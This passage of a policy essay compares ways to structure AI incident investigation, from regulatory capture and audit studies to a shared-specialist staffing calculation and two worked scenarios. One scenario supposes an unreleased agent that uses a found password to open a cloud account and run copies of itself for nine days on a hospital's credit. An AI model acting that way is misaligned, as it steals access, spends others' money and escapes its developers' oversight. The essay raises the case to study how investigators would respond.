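The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares from 1938, admitted no new major airline in its first forty years. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual supplied up to 15% of the agency's revenue before the bank failed in 2008. An AI regulator that charged fees to a handful of developers would depend on each of them even more.

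Specialised courts can fail in the same way. Congress created a Commerce Court in 1910 to hear appeals about railway regulation. Many people thought it favoured the railway companies. In January 1913 the Senate removed one of the court's judges, Robert Archbald, for seeking business favours from companies, including railways with cases before the court. Congress abolished the court later that year.

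Other cases suggest the opposite. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated both railways and trucking from 1935 and protected established companies in both from competition, so overseeing two industries did not keep it impartial. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a single-industry regulator, began to dismantle its own controls under Alfred Kahn, who became its chairman in 1977 and achieved what decades of criticism had not.

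Several failures also had causes unrelated to the number of industries the agency oversaw. Savings banks could change their legal status and so choose their regulator, which gave the Office of Thrift Supervision a reason to be lenient. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, both collected revenue from drilling and regulated its safety. An agency covering many industries might have behaved just as badly under either arrangement.

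This evidence is weak because it consists of individual histories, and people remember the failures. The argument about staff careers is still persuasive, and it applies strongly to AI because few companies can use the most specialised skills. However, an agency with a broader remit may know little about AI. It would then have to rely on developers to explain their systems, and might adopt their views even if they offered its staff no jobs. Capture is also less of a threat to a board that only investigates, because it has no licences to grant or fines to waive.

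### Who audits dangerous industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked instead when a government should audit companies itself and when it should leave the work to private auditors. They studied nine systems of oversight. One, in the EU, covered large online platforms. The other eight, in the United States, covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

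They scored each industry on *criticality*, which combines four measures:

- how uncertain the risks are, judged by the length of the technical standards and the share still in development
- how badly an accident could hurt outsiders, judged mainly by Britain's national register of risks
- how costly it is to check a company's claims, judged by how intrusive the tests are
- how sensitive the evidence is, judged by the strictest secrecy rules that apply to it

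They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. For AI they assumed two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

That is higher than their figures for nuclear power (1,500) and air transport (1,030). Government agencies were generally more involved in auditing where criticality and concentration were high. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, public bodies assess the private laboratories that collect and judge the evidence.

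Stein and colleagues assume that an audit works best when the auditor suits the industry, and then describe what governments already do. They did not measure whether any of these systems works, so an AI regulator that follows the pattern will copy any mistakes governments have made. The study also covers only nine cases, and some of the scores are debatable. For instance, the main text describes audit information about radio devices as less sensitive, but the appendix gives it the highest sensitivity rating because export controls apply.

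AI's position is even less certain. Across all the factors, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and credit ratings 1.5. Advanced AI scored from 1.7, slightly above credit ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be.

An agency that tests products itself needs many technical specialists. They make up more than 70% of the FDA's audit teams. An agency that mainly supervises private auditors can manage with more generalists. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run the tests that require access to a model's inner workings or to dangerous information. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle the simpler standard tests and most checks of governance and security.

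One estimate is that direct testing would take hundreds of public employees in the United States or the EU. The figure is very rough because it comes from dividing each agency's audit staff by its industry's revenue and multiplying by the AI industry's revenue. A rise in AI prices would therefore increase the estimate even if inspectors had no more work to do. Still, the EU's enforcement unit has only 36 people, and that gap is too large for the method alone to explain.

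### Three options for AI

A review body can specialise in a technology or in a setting. An AI board would investigate one technology across banks, hospitals and power stations, while a hospital investigator covers every technology that hospitals use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes a common objection to nuclear models for AI, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. Nuclear inspectors know roughly which buildings to visit, but an AI board's remit could in principle cover almost any accident that involves a computer.

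A government could choose between:

- one AI board that reviews AI incidents in every sector
- a joint cyber and AI board, which both US bills would create
- AI specialists inside the existing investigators for transport, health care and other sectors, supported by a shared central unit

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown's CSET, proposes a system that partly fits the last of these. In this *federated* system, a central authority sets minimum requirements for reporting incidents and each agency adapts them to its own field. A health agency might add rules on patient privacy, for example, but it would still classify incidents in the same way as a transport agency.

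Supporters of a shared reporting system argue mainly that separate systems produce data that nobody can combine. Health care in the United States relied on voluntary reports and ended up with missing incidents and incompatible records. AI incident data already has this problem on a small scale. In 2023 one public database listed 547 incidents and another had more than 1,100 entries on incidents and controversies, but the two defined and classified harm differently.

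CSET's proposal combines federated, sector-specific reporting with a single independent AI board that handles investigations. It therefore does not support dividing investigators among sectors.

The case for a shared central unit rests partly on the shortage of experts. Suppose four sector investigators each get one serious AI case a year, at random times, and each case takes an AI specialist six months. For a group of *c* specialists, the share of cases that arrive when all of them are busy is:

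(*a*^*c* / *c*!) / Σ (*a*^*k* / *k*!), for *k* from 0 to *c*

Here *a* is the number of cases per year multiplied by the length of each in years. Engineers developed this formula for telephone exchanges. If each investigator has its own specialist, *a* is 0.5 and a third of cases find the specialist busy. If all four investigators share a pool of specialists, *a* is 2.

| Arrangement | Cases that find no specialist free |
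|---|---|
| Four investigators with one specialist each | 33% |
| Shared pool of four | 9.5% |
| Shared pool of three | 21% |

Three shared specialists would therefore miss fewer cases than four separate ones. The calculation assumes that each of them can work in any sector, which board C's investigators would have disputed. It also leaves out the knowledge a specialist gains by staying in one field. A reasonable compromise would give each specialist a home sector and let them help elsewhere when needed.

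### A hospital warning system that misses patients

Suppose a hospital group uses AI to warn nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A software company built the tool on a large developer's general-purpose model. When the developer updates the model, the tool starts to miss patients whose notes contain certain abbreviations. Nurses already ignore many of its warnings because so many are false. Several patients die before a doctor notices the pattern.

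In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that a widely used sepsis tool had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at their hospital, although it had raised alerts for 18% of all patients it monitored.

An AI board would be good at finding the update. It could ask the developer for both versions of the model, run them on the same notes and check whether other products had the same fault. It would be much less likely to understand the ward, and might not know whether earlier treatment would have saved these patients or why a nurse with twelve patients stops responding to alarms. If the Scandinavian results apply, a board of AI engineers would describe the model in detail and cover staffing only briefly.

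A joint cyber and AI board might not review a slow AI failure in a hospital, because there was no security breach. Even with a wider remit, it would have to choose between that case and the latest attack on a power grid, and would probably choose the attack.

Health investigators working with an AI specialist have the best chance of finding both parts of the explanation. The investigators know how a ward works and which records to ask for, and the specialist knows to ask when the model last changed. This arrangement is weakest in dealing with the developer, which may be in another country and have no dealings with a health agency. The central unit would need its own legal power to demand the two versions of the model. It should also send the finding to every other sector, since an insurer or an emergency call centre may have built something on the same model.

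This option works only in sectors that already have an investigative body for AI specialists to join. England has a statutory body that investigates safety failures in health care, and the Dutch board covers health care too. The United States has nothing comparable to the NTSB for hospitals, so an American health agency would have to create an investigative body before AI specialists could join it.

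### An agent that rents its own computers

Now suppose a developer's staff are using an unreleased agent for research. The agent finds a password, opens an account with a cloud company and runs copies of itself there for nine days, paying with credit that belongs to a hospital. The cloud company closes the account, and nobody is hurt.

A joint cyber and AI board would probably get the facts fastest, because its investigators would know how to secure the cloud company's logs, trace the password and check for other copies. But they might stop too soon. Cedergren and Petersen cite the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's observation that investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar explanation or find something they can fix. A stolen password is familiar and easy to fix, so the board might recommend better password storage without ever asking why the agent tried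 to get more computers.

An AI board would be more likely to ask that question and to look for the answer in the agent's training, but it would have to borrow people to trace the intrusion. Its members would also be the most likely to have ties to the developer.

Sector investigators would struggle with this case because it belongs to no sector. The hospital lost some money, but the cause was not medical. The health investigators could reasonably expect a communications regulator to deal with the cloud company, and the regulator could expect the police to deal with the theft. The central unit would have to lead the investigation itself, so it would need full-time investigators, secure computers and the power to demand evidence, which would effectively make it a small AI board.

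Sector investigators should therefore lead when the harm arises from using AI in their field, and the central unit should lead when an incident begins at the developer or reaches several sectors. Countries that already have a capable cyber board could put the central unit there, provided the unit keeps its own staff for model behaviour and may investigate cases that involve no intrusion. A country as small as the Netherlands would do better to add AI specialists to its existing board than to build a new one.

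Board B's practices are a better model for the unit and the sector investigators than board C's shared building, because putting them in one organisation would not make them cooperate. All investigators could take the same basic course, use the same method for large cases and spend some weeks each year on a colleague's investigation in another field. The unit should also be able to ask to join a case without waiting for an invitation, so it could receive a short notice of every case that might concern it, as the divisions of a panel do. If nobody has agreed to lead within two days, the unit should start securing the evidence.
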